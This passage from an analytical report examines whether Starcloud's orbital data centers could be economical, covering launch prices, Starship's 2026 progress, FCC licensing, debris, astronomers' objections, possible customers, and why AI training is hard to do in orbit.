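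For an investor, a break-even launch price of $500 per kilogram is therefore close to the best case. It assumes a satellite that weighs 15 kilograms per kilowatt and costs $5 million per megawatt, expensive infrastructure on Earth, and investors who see satellites as no riskier than buildings. A launch price between $100 and $200 would be a safer threshold for expecting orbit to be cheaper. More expensive electricity on Earth would let orbit compete at slightly higher launch prices. Each extra cent per kWh raises the break-even price by about $29 per kilogram for Starcloud's satellite and $11 for one that weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt.

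Andrew McCalip, a space engineer, made a calculator that puts the cost of a 1 GW orbital data center at $42.4 billion, almost three times that of its equivalent on Earth, according to an article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. His figure for Earth must be a little over $14 billion, much less than Forethought's estimate for the chips alone, so he probably compared only infrastructure and energy.

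The consulting firm Bain & Company, which assumed that chips cost the same in orbit as on Earth, thought orbital data centers could begin to scale up in the early 2030s.

The most detailed model may be SemiAnalysis' *Space Datacenter TCO Model*, which covers every year from 2026 to 2050 and lets users change the satellite's lifespan, the cost of capital and how busy the chips are. SemiAnalysis sells it to institutions and has not published its break-even price. An investor who bought the model would still have to decide which of its two main scenarios is more likely. One has plenty of chips and rapid construction on Earth. The other, named after Elon Musk, combines limited supply on Earth with fast progress in launch.

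### How much customers would save

Starcloud needs launch prices well below break-even, because at break-even a customer has no financial reason to move to orbit. The savings below that price are limited because the chips, which Forethought puts at $25,600 per kilowatt, cost the same in both places. On Starcloud's figures, the other costs of a data center on Earth come to only $8,500 to $10,200 per kilowatt over five years, with the cost of the building spread over 15 years.

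With launch at $100 per kilogram, a Starcloud-3 would cost $6,500 per kilowatt to build and launch. A customer would save 6% to 10% of the total cost of computing, including chips. Even if launch were free, the saving would be only 10% to 14%. Forethought found similar savings. It estimated that orbit would be 7% cheaper than a grid-connected data center at $100 per kilogram and 19% cheaper at $50, but for the $50 estimate it also assumed much lighter hardware.

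The saving looks larger to a company that sells hosting. Starcloud wants customers to bring their own chips, so it would compete only on the cost of space, power and cooling. At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, those costs would be 24% to 36% lower than on Earth, enough for Starcloud to offer a discount and still make a profit. But customers would be risking chips worth about four times as much as the satellite and its launch, and they would lose the whole saving if the chips did 6% to 10% less work in orbit.

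## When cheap launch and a licence could be had

SpaceX advertises $7,000 per kilogram to launch small satellites to the kind of orbit Starcloud wants, 14 times Johnston's break-even price. He is counting on Starship to close that gap. The rocket has to work and fly often, and SpaceX has to sell cheap launches on it to a company that wants to compete with SpaceX's own data centers.

### Launch prices in 2026

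SpaceX's *Smallsat Rideshare Program* charges $350,000 to launch up to 50 kilograms on a shared Falcon 9, and $7,000 for each additional kilogram. At those rates, launching one 450-kilogram Starcloud-2 would cost $3.15 million, or about $394,000 for each of its eight kilowatts. SpaceX negotiates separately for satellites that need custom fittings, so Starcloud may be paying a different price.

A whole Falcon 9 costs $74 million, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX's Tuesday twilight Falcon 9 rocket launch sends 29 Starlink satellites* (2026). The 29 satellites on that launch would weigh 16.7 tonnes at 575 kilograms each, and a customer launching the same mass would pay about $4,400 per kilogram. New Glenn, a larger rocket from Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin, costs an estimated $68 million. Blue Origin advertises a capacity of 45 tonnes to low orbit, according to Zou and Burch's *Breaking Down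 the Orbital Launch Market* (2026), so a full New Glenn would cost about $1,500 per kilogram.

Voyager Technologies, a space company, disclosed in its annual report that a Starship launch would cost it $90 million. Okafor (2026), in *Voyager's 10-K Accidentally Disclosed the Most Important Number in Space Economics*, divided this by 150 tonnes to get $600 per kilogram. But a rocket can carry less to Starcloud's near-polar orbit, because it gets no help from Earth's rotation. If Starship could lift 100 tonnes there, as Starcloud's white paper assumed, the price would be $900 per kilogram.

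| Launch | Price per kilogram | Launch cost per kilowatt for Starcloud-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 rideshare | $7,000 | $105,000 |
| Full Falcon 9 | About $4,400 | About $66,000 |
| Full New Glenn | About $1,500 | About $23,000 |
| Full Starship, at Voyager's price | $600–$900 | $9,000–$13,500 |
| Johnston's break-even price | $500 | $7,500 |

Even Voyager's price is therefore too high for Starcloud. But Voyager is buying a single launch, and a company that ordered dozens might get a discount.

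### How reuse lowers the cost

Falcon 9 lands its booster, the large first stage, and flies it again, but loses the upper stage on every launch. SpaceX designed Starship to reuse both stages. A launch company's own cost is roughly:

Cost per kilogram = (cost of building the rocket ÷ number of flights + refurbishment + fuel + launch operations) ÷ payload

Suppose a rocket costs $100 million to build and carries 100 tonnes. If it flies once, the hardware alone costs $1,000 per kilogram. Over ten flights that falls to $100, and over a hundred flights to $10. By then the other costs matter more. Weeks of heat shield repairs after each flight could use up much of the saving, and launch pads and their staff cost almost the same whether the rocket flies once a month or every day. For launches to become really cheap, Starship has to fly often and need little work between flights.

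Reusing only the booster would not make launch cheap enough for Starcloud. A Falcon 9 launch costs SpaceX about $15 million, according to Ars Technica reporting cited by Spaceflight Now. With a full load of Starlink satellites, that is about $900 per kilogram before SpaceX makes any profit.

### Whether customers get the savings

SpaceX charges almost five times what a Falcon 9 launch reportedly costs it. Customers still gained a great deal when the company entered the market. Its stock market prospectus, as cited by Zou and Burch, lists a historical average launch cost of about $18,500 per kilogram, compared with about $2,700 for the early Falcon 9. But most of that drop came before SpaceX routinely reused boosters.

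Prices have risen since then. The list price of a Falcon 9 was $67 million in 2022, $70 million in 2025 and $74 million in 2026. When the rideshare program was new, SpaceX charged $1 million for 200 kilograms, or $5,000 per kilogram, SpaceNews reported. The rate per kilogram was $6,000 by late 2024 and is now $7,000. Inflation explains most of these increases. But over the same years, SpaceX went from flying each booster a handful of times to flying some more than 30 times, and it passed little or none of the saving on to customers.

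If SpaceX kept the same markup on Starship, its cost would have to fall to about $100 per kilogram for Starcloud to pay $500. A Starship launch carrying 150 tonnes would then cost SpaceX $15 million, about what a Falcon 9 launch carrying a ninth as much reportedly costs it now. For Starcloud to pay $100 per kilogram, Forethought's break-even price for a whole data center, a Starship launch would have to cost SpaceX about $3 million.

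The prospectus says Starship could cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99% from the historical average, to $185 per kilogram or less. If that figure is the price to customers, it would easily meet Johnston's target. If it is SpaceX's own cost, the price with Falcon 9's markup would be about $900 per kilogram. SpaceX might accept a smaller markup to fill a much larger rocket, or because rivals force it to, but Falcon 9's history gives investors little reason to assume it will.

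### Starship's record

Starship made rapid progress in the second half of 2026. The current model, Version 3, first flew earlier in the year, on the rocket's 12th test flight. In July, Flight 13 released the first operational next-generation Starlink satellites but did not go into orbit (Boyle, 2026, *Lucky 13! Starship Deploys Starlink Satellites and Splashes Down Intact*).

Starship reached orbit for the first time on Flight 14, on September 28, and deployed 26 Starlinks. One of the booster's 33 engines and one of the upper stage's six shut down early (Boyle, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*). SpaceX ended the flight after nearly two orbits. Flight 15 carried another 26 Starlinks on November 13. Its upper stage flew for 22.5 hours before returning to the Texas launch tower, where SpaceX caught an upper stage for the first time, using two mechanical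 arms (Boyle, 2026, *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*).

SpaceX had also planned to catch the booster on that flight, but the booster diverted to the sea after a fuel alarm. SpaceX has caught three boosters of earlier versions and reflown two of them, but has not yet recovered a Version 3 booster. It has never reflown an upper stage. Greenwood (2026), in *What Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*, notes that engineers still have to check the heat shield and engines before they know whether this upper stage could fly again.

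So Starship can now deliver satellites and bring its upper stage home, but SpaceX hasn't yet shown that it can do this cheaply. Falcon 9 took about a decade to go from its first booster landing, in December 2015, to 165 launches a year, in 2025, with the first reflight of a booster in March 2017. SpaceX now has far more experience and money, so Starship should get there faster. Musk's target is 10,000 launches a year by 2030, according to Wall (2026), in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*. Meeting it would take more than one launch an hour, whereas Starship flew four times in the first ten and a half months of 2026.

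Johnston said in one interview that he expected Starship to be available to commercial customers in mid to late 2028, and in another that it would be 2028 or 2029. Before September these dates looked optimistic. Now a first launch for Starcloud in 2028 or 2029 seems quite possible, if SpaceX wants to sell one. But the first commercial launches will probably be more expensive than Starcloud needs, because SpaceX will still be learning how to reuse the rocket and many other customers will want to fly on it.

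### Getting a place on Starship

Starship has so far carried only SpaceX's own satellites, which leave through a narrow slot that suits wide, flat designs. Most commercial satellites do not fit. SpaceX has offered a version with a larger door, but Foust (2026) writes in *Coming to terms with the end of the Falcon 9* that it is unclear when customers will be able to use it. Starcloud designed Starcloud-3 for the Starlink dispenser so that it could fly on the current version. This may put Starcloud ahead of larger satellite companies that have to wait for the larger door.

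The bigger problem is SpaceX's own demand for launches. Wall reports that the company wants 100,000 next-generation Starlinks and a million satellites for Starmind, its planned network of orbital data centers. At fifty satellites per launch, the two networks would take 22,000 launches. NASA also needs Starship for its Moon landings, and each landing will take several launches because the lander has to refuel in orbit. Dominik (2026), in *A New Era for Space Launch?*, suggests that SpaceX may see little use for Starship as a commercial launcher.

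Starcloud's full constellation of 88,000 satellites would take 1,760 launches at 50 satellites per launch. If each satellite lasted five years, replacing them would take 352 launches a year, slightly more than the whole world made in 2025. Starcloud can start with far fewer satellites, but the full constellation makes sense only if Starship flies much more often than any rocket has so far.

SpaceX is preparing for that with new pads in Florida and a planned site in Louisiana. Each site needs an environmental review, and regulators limit how often rockets can launch from it. In 2025, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration allowed up to 25 Starship launches a year from Texas. An orbital data center therefore still depends on land and permits at the launch site.

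### The shortage of Falcon 9 launches

Until Starship is available, Starcloud depends on Falcon 9, which SpaceX is phasing out. Earlier in 2026, companies reported that SpaceX had stopped taking rideshare reservations beyond late 2028 or early 2029. Foust reported that in September, executives at an industry conference in Paris said privately that buying a Falcon 9 for any commercial mission had become effectively impossible.

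Falcon 9 will probably keep flying after 2028, the retirement year The Next Web gave in August. SpaceX has not formally announced a retirement date. Its prospectus says that Falcon 9 launches will decrease over time but the rocket will remain important for NASA crews and national security missions, and Dominik puts the last flight in the early 2030s. The retirement will affect commercial buyers like Starcloud much sooner, because companies usually book launches years ahead.

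Starcloud-2 has a place on a rocket, but its launch has slipped from October 2026 to 2027. The delay could be due to a full rocket or a late satellite. SpaceX flies rideshares to sun-synchronous orbits, which include the dawn-dusk orbit, only about every four months, so a satellite that is a few weeks late can be delayed by about four months. SpaceX lets late customers put their whole payment toward another flight for a fee of 5% to 10%, or about $160,000 to $315,000 for Starcloud-2 at list price.

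The shortage matters most for Johnston's fallback plan, which is to rely on edge computing for income if Starship comes late. Starcloud would still have to launch the satellites that do this work. If Starship slipped to 2031, Starcloud would need rockets for them in 2029 and 2030, when SpaceX may no longer be selling places on Falcon 9.

Starcloud could buy launch space from a company that has already reserved it. Exolaunch, the German launch broker that EQT agreed to buy in June, has contracts for space on SpaceX's rideshares through 2028. This could help Starcloud launch a few more satellites, but it could not make up for a long delay to Starship.

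### Other rockets

New Glenn is the nearest alternative in size. With a 45-tonne payload, it could in theory carry 15 Starcloud-3 satellites, or 3 MW. Launch would still cost three times Johnston's break-even price, because the estimated $68 million per flight includes a new upper stage each time.

New Glenn is also grounded. It flew twice in 2025 and once in April 2026. In May, one exploded on its launch pad during a ground test, and in October Dominik expected repairs to delay any new launch contracts until 2027. Blue Origin is developing a larger version and hopes to launch it more than 100 times a year, but has not said when.

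Stoke Space, a startup that NFX also backs, is building Nova, a rocket with two reusable stages. It raised $1 billion in September and plans a first launch in early 2027, according to *Stoke Space raises $1 billion for fully reusable rockets* (Dinner, 2026). A later version of Nova would lift about 15 tonnes, enough for five Starcloud-3 satellites totalling 1 MW. Full reuse could eventually make Nova cheap per kilogram, but Stoke has yet to reach orbit, and new rockets usually take years to fly reliably and often.

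Rocket Lab, which mostly launches small satellites, expects to charge around $55 million per launch for Neutron, a medium-sized rocket that has yet to fly. Vulcan, from the American company United Launch Alliance, was grounded in September, and customers SpaceX has turned away are already approaching European launch companies. Starcloud could probably launch a few more small satellites with these companies, but none of them is likely to offer launch at $500 per kilogram before 2030.

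### The sceptics on timing

In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called data centers in space "ridiculous" under current conditions. He compared launch costs with the cost of power on Earth and asked how anyone would repair a broken chip in orbit. He thought the idea would make sense someday but would not "matter at scale this decade", according to Fox Business' *Altman calls Musk's space data center plans 'ridiculous'*. Elon Musk had just predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two or three years.

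Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), made a similar case that month. He said that server racks are heavy and that the cost of getting them into space is "massive". He also said there were not enough rockets to launch the million satellites SpaceX had proposed. *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman pushes back* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Amazon itself had recently asked for more time to launch the first 1,600 satellites of its own internet network.

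Both men have a stake in the answer. OpenAI competes with Musk's AI company and has committed to huge data centers on the ground, while AWS rents out computing from more than 900 of them. But AWS hardware will also fly on Starcloud-2.

Supporters of orbital computing can reply that Altman and Garman are judging it by present launch prices. This is a fair answer to Garman's point about cost. Johnston agrees with Garman about the present, saying that Starcloud cannot compete with data centers on Earth at Falcon 9 prices, but Garman also expected launch to get cheaper. Starship had not yet reached orbit when Altman and Garman spoke, and its success since then weakens their objection on cost. Their other objections have held up better. Cheaper launch makes spare satellites cheaper but does not repair broken chips, and rockets became harder to buy during 2026.

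Altman is probably right that orbital data centers will not matter at scale this decade. Ten full Starship launches by the end of 2030 would be a remarkable success for Starcloud, and would give it about 100 MW in orbit. Smith and colleagues expect American data centers to use an average of 74 GW that year, more than 700 times as much. But Starcloud's investors could still do well. Venture funds often wait ten years for a return, and that many launches could make the company very valuable even if they added little to the world's supply of computing.

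### A license for 88,000 satellites

Johnston argues for orbit partly because it avoids the permits that slow building on Earth. Starcloud still needs a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the radio frequencies that American satellites use and reviews operators' plans to avoid leaving debris. Starcloud applied in February 2026 for up to 88,000 satellites with a combined 20 GW of computing. The Next Web still described this as a request in August, and the FCC appears to have made no public decision by early December.

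Even if the FCC takes another year or two, Starcloud will have an advantage over companies building on Earth, because one license could cover 20 GW in orbit. The same capacity on Earth would take 200 data centers of 100 MW, each with its own site, neighbors and grid connection. But one refusal or expensive condition could also affect the whole constellation.

Under its long-standing rules, the FCC also expects an operator to launch half of a large constellation within six years of approval and the rest within nine. To meet the first deadline, Starcloud would have to launch 44,000 satellites, enough to fill 880 Starships, or an average of 147 launches a year. If it missed a deadline, it could lose the right to launch the remaining satellites. The FCC can extend or waive these deadlines, and Starcloud would surely ask it to.

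### Crowding and disposal

The dawn-dusk orbit attracts everyone who wants constant sunlight. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy, 2026) reports that Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 data center satellites, and that Google and the Chinese company Adaspace have plans of their own. Starcloud alone wants eight times as many satellites as SpaceX's Starlink, the largest network ever built, which now has about 11,000.

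Starcloud's satellites would also be much larger. Each Starcloud-3 needs about 1,130 square meters of solar panels by Turyshev's method, compared with 105 on a current Starlink. All 88,000 would have about 99 square kilometers of panels, some 86 times the combined area on today's Starlinks. The chance of being hit by debris grows with area, and more than a million pieces between one and ten centimeters across are already in low orbit. At the roughly 10 kilometers per second Marcy expects, a one-kilogram piece would strike with about 50 million joules, roughly the energy of 12 kilograms of TNT.

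One collision can create thousands of fragments, which can hit other satellites and create more. Operators avoid most collisions by steering, so the main danger comes from satellites that stop responding. If 1% of Starcloud's satellites failed this way, the company would have 880 uncontrolled satellites in orbit, each weighing about three tonnes. At 500 kilometers, the thin air would drag them down within years, but at 800 kilometers they could stay up for a century or more.

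Even satellites that work properly would have to come down at the end of their five-year life, at a rate of 17,600 a year, or about 48 a day. They would bring about 145 tonnes of material into the atmosphere daily, more than three times the 44 tonnes that NASA estimates arrives naturally from meteoroids. Scientists do not yet know how much harm this much burned metal would do to the ozone layer. If the harm proved serious, regulators might limit the total mass that operators could burn up, which would especially affect Starcloud because it plans to replace its satellites every five years.

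### What astronomers object to

Satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit stay in sunlight when the ground below is dark. Marcy, an astronomer, calculates that they would be visible for about 90 minutes after sunset and another 90 before sunrise. He also finds that a 5 GW orbital data center with panels four kilometers across, like the one in Starcloud's 2024 white paper, could shine 100 times brighter than the brightest stars. That result does not apply to the satellites in the company's FCC application.

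The same method gives a milder result for Starcloud-3. Marcy assumes that brightness grows with panel area, so a Starcloud-3 would be about 11 times as bright as a current Starlink. On the magnitude scale astronomers use, lower numbers are brighter, and the faintest stars visible to the naked eye are about magnitude 6. Starlinks are usually between 6 and 7.5, so a Starcloud-3 would be between about 3.4 and 4.9, easily visible under a dark sky but fainter than the best-known stars.

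This estimate assumes that Starcloud makes its satellites as unreflective as SpaceX has made Starlink, but tens of thousands of them would still leave streaks across telescope images at dusk and dawn, when astronomers search for asteroids close to the Sun. Astronomers can file objections with the FCC, though they cannot veto a license. The FCC has previously told SpaceX to work with the National Science Foundation on protecting observatories. If it set similar conditions for Starcloud, the company might have to add darker coatings or sunshades, which would make a satellite with almost no spare weight allowance heavier. Or it could have to turn the panels partly away from the Sun at dusk and dawn, which would reduce their output.

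## Who would buy computing in orbit

Johnston expects Starcloud to sell first to the operators of other satellites, and later to companies whose users are on Earth. A satellite operator may pay a great deal to process data in orbit if it can't easily send that data to the ground. A company that runs a chatbot can use any data center with a good connection, so it will choose orbit only if orbit is cheaper or available sooner.

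Turyshev divides the possible work into three classes. Space-native processing handles data that satellites collect, so that only a short result has to reach the ground. Communications-integrated edge computing adds chips to a relay or internet network whose operator already pays for the satellites, links and ground stations. General computing for users on Earth competes directly with ordinary data centers. He thinks the first two could work as early businesses because each avoids part of the cost of operating in orbit. He is doubtful about general computing, which avoids none of that cost. Starcloud, which has no relay network of its own, plans to start with space-native processing and then grow large through general computing.

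### Computing for other satellites

In his Sequoia Capital interview, Johnston gave the example of a radar satellite, which can image the ground through cloud and darkness. It might collect 5 gigabytes of data a second, while its radio sends about 1 gigabit a second when a ground station is in range. A byte is eight bits, so each second of radar data takes 40 seconds to send. With ten minutes of contact per orbit, the satellite could send 75 gigabytes, or 15 seconds of radar data. Johnston said operators discard or never use about 90% of what they collect. On these numbers, a satellite that ran its radar for two and a half minutes per orbit would be unable to send 90% of its data.

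A Starcloud satellite could receive the raw data by laser, search it and send down only the answer. Johnston described a customer with 10 terabytes of ocean imagery who wants to find a ship. The ship's position and a small picture would fit in a megabyte, one ten-millionth of the original data. In May, Starcloud agreed to buy more than 50 small laser terminals from SpaceX for over 25 satellites, The Next Web reported. Each link carries up to 25 gigabits a second, and at that rate the 10 terabytes would arrive in a little under an hour.

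But the laser could also make Starcloud unnecessary. A radar satellite with a laser terminal could send its raw data through a relay network to a data center on the ground, where computing is far cheaper. Starcloud would then win only the customers who find the relay too expensive or who don't want to depend on ground stations in a crisis. The second group may well include military customers.

Operators can also put better computers on their own satellites. In September, Loft Orbital and Marlan Space awarded a $1 billion contract for 50 satellites with AI on board, according to SatNews' *Loft Orbital and Marlan Space Award $1 Billion Contract* (2026).

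Thummala and Falco (2025), in *When to compute in space*, offer a method for choosing among these options. Their model compares a satellite's own flight computer, an orbital data center, a computer at the ground station and an ordinary data center. It first rules out any location that breaks a hard requirement, such as a maximum delay. It then turns each location's delay, reliability, energy use, cost and other measures into scores from 0 to 1, and averages them with weights that the mission's engineers choose. The last step is a penalty for missing information:

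Final score = weighted average − λ × (1 − share of the total weight with known data)

The engineers set λ between 0 and 1, with a higher value if they are more worried about gaps in the data.

The first test case was software that detects intruders in a spacecraft's computer systems and has to respond within 250 milliseconds. The two ground options took 320 and 600 milliseconds, which ruled them out. The orbital data center scored 0.745 and the flight computer 0.742.

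Even this narrow win is doubtful. Before the penalty, the flight computer was ahead by 0.806 to 0.801. The same measures were missing for both, so the formula should have penalized them equally and kept the flight computer ahead. The inputs were also illustrative rather than measured. But the example does show that Starcloud's closest competitor for urgent work is the computer already on the customer's satellite.

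Thummala and Falco add that security can override any score. A mission that cannot manage its encryption keys on someone else's satellite cannot process its data there, however low the price. Starcloud will have to meet requirements like this to win much military work.

### What satellite operators might pay

Johnston says these customers pay about a thousand times the ground price for an hour of chip time, but this is hard to check because neither Starcloud nor its customers have published a price. If a chip-hour costs about $2 on the ground, it would cost about $2,000 in orbit at that multiple. The two Starcloud-2 satellites might run 16 large chips between them, which would provide about 140,000 chip-hours a year. Selling all of those hours would bring in about $280 million a year.

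Starcloud is very unlikely to sell nearly that many. The price is so high partly because there are hardly any data-center chips in orbit, and it will probably fall as Starcloud and others launch more. Customers may also need very little computing time. A customer that searched radar images on one chip for five minutes a day would use 30 hours a year and pay about $61,000.

There is little public evidence of how large this market is. The Loft Orbital contract shows that operators are willing to spend on AI in orbit, but its average of $20 million per satellite pays for whole satellites with their own computers. If a tenth of the contract's value went on computing, that would be $100 million over several years, and outside suppliers might get none of it.

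Starcloud had disclosed no revenue by May 2026, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. Sacra thought meaningful, regular revenue from computing was unlikely before 2027. It also reported that Starcloud had committed contracts with operators of Earth-observation satellites, and called these the clearest sign of near-term demand. Quartz (2026) compared several orbital computing startups in June and found that their strategies differed sharply because they disagreed about who would buy computing in orbit before launches become cheap.

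### Serving users on Earth

AI inference for people on Earth is a far larger market. Johnston said the constellation could run chatbots, voice agents, office software and video generation, with a delay of under 50 milliseconds, the same as Starlink's.

The dawn-dusk orbit makes that figure optimistic. At noon on an equinox, a user at 40 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Philadelphia, is about 5,500 kilometers from the nearest point beneath the satellites' path. A signal would take around 40 milliseconds to travel there and back through relay satellites at the speed of light. The trip up to orbit and down again adds a few more milliseconds, as does routing.

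The extra delay would hardly matter for most AI work. A chatbot usually takes much longer than that to write an answer, and Johnston pointed out that people on a video call don't notice a delay of 200 milliseconds.

The orbit has a more serious effect on how Starcloud reaches its customers. Around an equinox, a ground station in Philadelphia would have the satellites above its horizon only within about two hours of sunrise or sunset. For the rest of the day, Starcloud would need relay satellites or stations elsewhere, such as near the poles. Johnston considers this problem solved, because Starlink already relays data by laser, and Amazon and Kepler are building networks too. He also said Starcloud could eventually relay data through its own satellites.

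Lasers can send data directly to the ground as well, but thick cloud blocks them. If each ground station has clear sky half the time, and the weather at each is independent, the chance that at least one of n stations is clear is:

Chance of a clear station = 1 − 0.5ⁿ

One optical station gives 50% availability, four give 94% and ten give 99.9%. Turyshev puts the cost of a station at $5 million to $50 million, so ten would cost $50 million to $500 million. Stations in the same region often have the same weather, so a real network would need more stations or wider spacing.

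Adding stations helps less once the weather is no longer the main limit. Turyshev assumed that a satellite could reach a station only a fifth of the time, and that technical losses would cut the link's capacity by 30%. A laser with a peak rate of 100 gigabits a second would then average about 7 gigabits with one station, 13 with four and 14 with eight. These averages also assume that no satellite has to wait its turn, which would be difficult to achieve with 88,000 satellites.

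To find out which work fits through such a link, Turyshev uses a measure he calls communication intensity:

Communication intensity = data sent between orbit and ground ÷ energy the computers use

He calculates that a 1 MW satellite using a 200-gigabit laser and four stations could exchange up to 14.8 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour of computing. A smaller satellite has a higher limit because less computing shares the link. By the same method, a 200 kW Starcloud-3 could exchange about 74 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour.

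Chatbots stay far below this limit. Suppose each exchange uses 0.3 watt-hours and transfers a total of 10 kilobytes of text. A kilowatt-hour would then cover about 3,300 exchanges and 33 megabytes of data, less than a two-thousandth of the limit. Adding a one-megabyte image to every exchange would raise the total to only about 3.3 gigabytes.

Turyshev expects general computing in orbit to suit only a narrow set of jobs, such as simulations and offline rendering, which need little contact with Earth and can wait. He rules out interactive services that depend closely on users or stored data on the ground. This exclusion seems right for a service that constantly reads a huge database on Earth, but it is too strict for most AI inference, because the satellite can store the model and receive only the question.

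Data charges could still make some work too expensive. If a relay network charged one cent per gigabyte, data for a job that exchanged 15 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour would cost 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, three times Starcloud's target price for energy. Data for the text chatbot would cost about 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### Why training stays on the ground

In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, Kees van Berkel of Eindhoven University of Technology also found inference in orbit promising, provided that each satellite can handle its requests alone. The satellites would then not need to fly in formation or exchange much data. He estimated that a handful of racks could run eight copies of a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A rack of modern AI chips draws about 120 kW, so a Starcloud-3 should have enough power for at least one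 copy.

Training is much harder. Van Berkel compared a 1 GW data center of 8,000 racks with 8,000 satellites of about the same computing power, a few hundred meters apart. He treated a rack and a satellite as equal, so that any difference in speed would come from the network. On the ground, switches can connect any two racks in a few steps. For the satellites, he considered a flat sheet in which each has laser links to four others, and a cube in which each has links to six.

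In his model, every rack or satellite holds a full copy of the AI model and processes its own share of the training text. After each step, all 8,000 combine their corrections to keep the copies identical. The speed of this exchange depends on bisection bandwidth, the amount of data that can cross from one half of the network to the other each second.

For a trillion-parameter model that trains on a million tokens (word fragments) per step, van Berkel's figures imply that about 12 terabytes must cross the network each step. The calculations take only about three milliseconds. The last row below shows the transfer time, which is 12 terabytes divided by each network's bandwidth.

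| | Ground network | Satellites in a flat sheet | Satellites in a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data that can cross per second | 28,800 TB | 2.25 TB | 10 TB |
| Delay across the network | 4 microseconds | 1,800 microseconds | 600 microseconds |
| Time to exchange corrections | 0.4 milliseconds | 5.3 seconds | 1.2 seconds |

The satellites would spend nearly all their time waiting for data, so training would take about 400 times as long in the cube as on the ground, and about 1,800 times as long in the sheet. Van Berkel gave "100+ times" as a rough indication of the increase in cost and called his model crude.

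The penalty depends heavily on two of his assumptions. If each step used ten times as much text, the satellites would exchange corrections a tenth as often for the same amount of training, and the penalty would fall to about a tenth. He also assumed Starlink lasers that carry 100 gigabits a second, four times the capacity of the terminals Starcloud is buying. Google has proposed links of up to 10 terabits a second for satellites flying close together. Links that fast would reduce the cube's 400-fold penalty to about fourfold.

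Larger satellites would make things worse, because with eight times as much computing in each, the cube would shrink from 20 satellites on a side to 10, and only a quarter as many links would cross its middle. Van Berkel also considered adding satellites that act only as switches, like those in a ground network. All of these designs would have to steer tens of thousands of laser beams and keep working when satellites fail. He concluded that cost-effective training of the largest models in orbit is not credible within two to three years, and that even ten years looks optimistic.

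Thummala and Falco reached a similar result in their second test case, a training job loosely based on Google's plans. They assumed that a unit of training would cost $10 in orbit and $12 on the ground. The ground option still scored higher, 0.784 to 0.675, partly because of its better reliability and connections. Splitting the job between the two scored only 0.352. The inputs were hypothetical, but the result suggests that customers may turn down cheaper computing if it is harder to use.

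Johnston does not dispute much of this. He told Sequoia Capital that training a leading model would require docking together a structure as large as the biggest data center on Earth, perhaps 300 MW, and that the biggest might be 3 GW by the time Starcloud could do it. He expects training to become less than 1% of AI work. That estimate may be far too low, but Starcloud just needs inference to remain a large market, because the company could supply only a tiny part of it for many years.

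### Renting out the satellite

Johnston would rather Starcloud host other companies' chips than sell cloud computing itself. He compares Starcloud to Equinix, a large colocation company, and told GeekWire that in the long term it would be "more like an energy provider". Its customers would choose what to run on their chips and sell the computing to their own users.

This would greatly reduce the money Starcloud has to raise. The table shows the cost of filling one Starship with fifty Starcloud-3 satellites, based on the company's target of $1 million per satellite, Johnston's launch price of $500 per kilogram and Forethought's estimate for computing hardware.

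| | Colocation | Starcloud's own cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | $50 million | $50 million |
| Launch | $75 million | $75 million |
| Chips and other computing hardware | Customers pay | $256 million |
| Starcloud's total | $125 million | $381 million |

The $170 million from the March round could pay for the colocation version, but for less than half of the cloud version.

Profit margins would probably be higher too, as Johnston says, because Starcloud would not have to buy chips and recover their cost from customers. A profit of $25 million over the satellites' lives would be about 17% of its revenue from colocation, compared with about 6% from a cloud. But in a shortage of computing, the company that owns the chips can raise its prices. Starcloud would give up most of that gain to avoid the risk that the chips become outdated.

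Each Starcloud-3 would hold about $5 million of hardware that its owners could not repair or move. They will probably want insurance or a guarantee from Starcloud, and either would reduce the margin.

Johnston accepts that "nobody's going to trust us with their chips" until Starcloud has shown a few times that its satellites work. He therefore expects the company to begin by offering something like a cloud service itself, so it may have to pay for chips in its early years, when it has the least evidence to show a lender.

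The three cents per kWh in the letter of intent cannot cover the full cost of this service. At that price, a Starcloud-3 running constantly would earn about $53,000 a year, or $263,000 over five years, compared with $2.5 million to build and launch it. Starcloud would need about 29 cents per kWh to recover that money, and 11 cents even if the launch were free. The customer may have agreed to pay separate rent for space on the satellite, but if three cents is the whole price, Starcloud would lose money on every satellite at anything near its current costs.

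### Customers so far

| Organization | Known relationship | Strength of the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Crusoe | Will offer its cloud service from a Starcloud satellite | Signed agreement, value not public |
| Unnamed company | Energy at three cents per kWh | Letter of intent |
| US government agencies | Inference on the two Starcloud-2 satellites | Described as customers, values not public |
| Capella Space | Starcloud-1 has processed its radar data | Commercial use, terms not public |
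| AWS | Its server hardware will fly on Starcloud-2 | Partnership |
| Google Cloud | Starcloud went through its startup accelerator | Partnership |
| Nvidia | Supplies chips, works with Starcloud on a space module and owns shares | Partnership and investment |

Crusoe is the best-documented customer. Crusoe (2025) said in October 2025 that it would put Crusoe Cloud on a satellite due to launch in late 2026 and offer "limited GPU capacity" from orbit by early 2027. Johnston told GeekWire that the two companies had a contract under which Crusoe supplies and runs the chips. Starcloud-2 is now booked for 2027, so Crusoe's early-2027 date looks doubtful. The deal is mainly a test of whether the arrangement works, since each of these satellites has only 8 kW of power.

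Government work may be worth more. Johnston told Sequoia that Starcloud-1 was already running workloads for military customers, and The Next Web reported that US agencies will use both Starcloud-2 satellites. The radar processing for Capella is a real example of the service Johnston describes, though a customer may pay very little for a trial on a test satellite.

The best-known companies linked to Starcloud are the weakest evidence of demand. Starcloud's March release, in the copy on VCAOnline, describes Crusoe as an "early customer" and lists AWS, Google Cloud and Nvidia separately as partnerships. Payload called all four "customers and partners", which makes the list sound stronger. AWS and Nvidia both sell computing hardware, so Starcloud may be paying them.

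### If Starship is late

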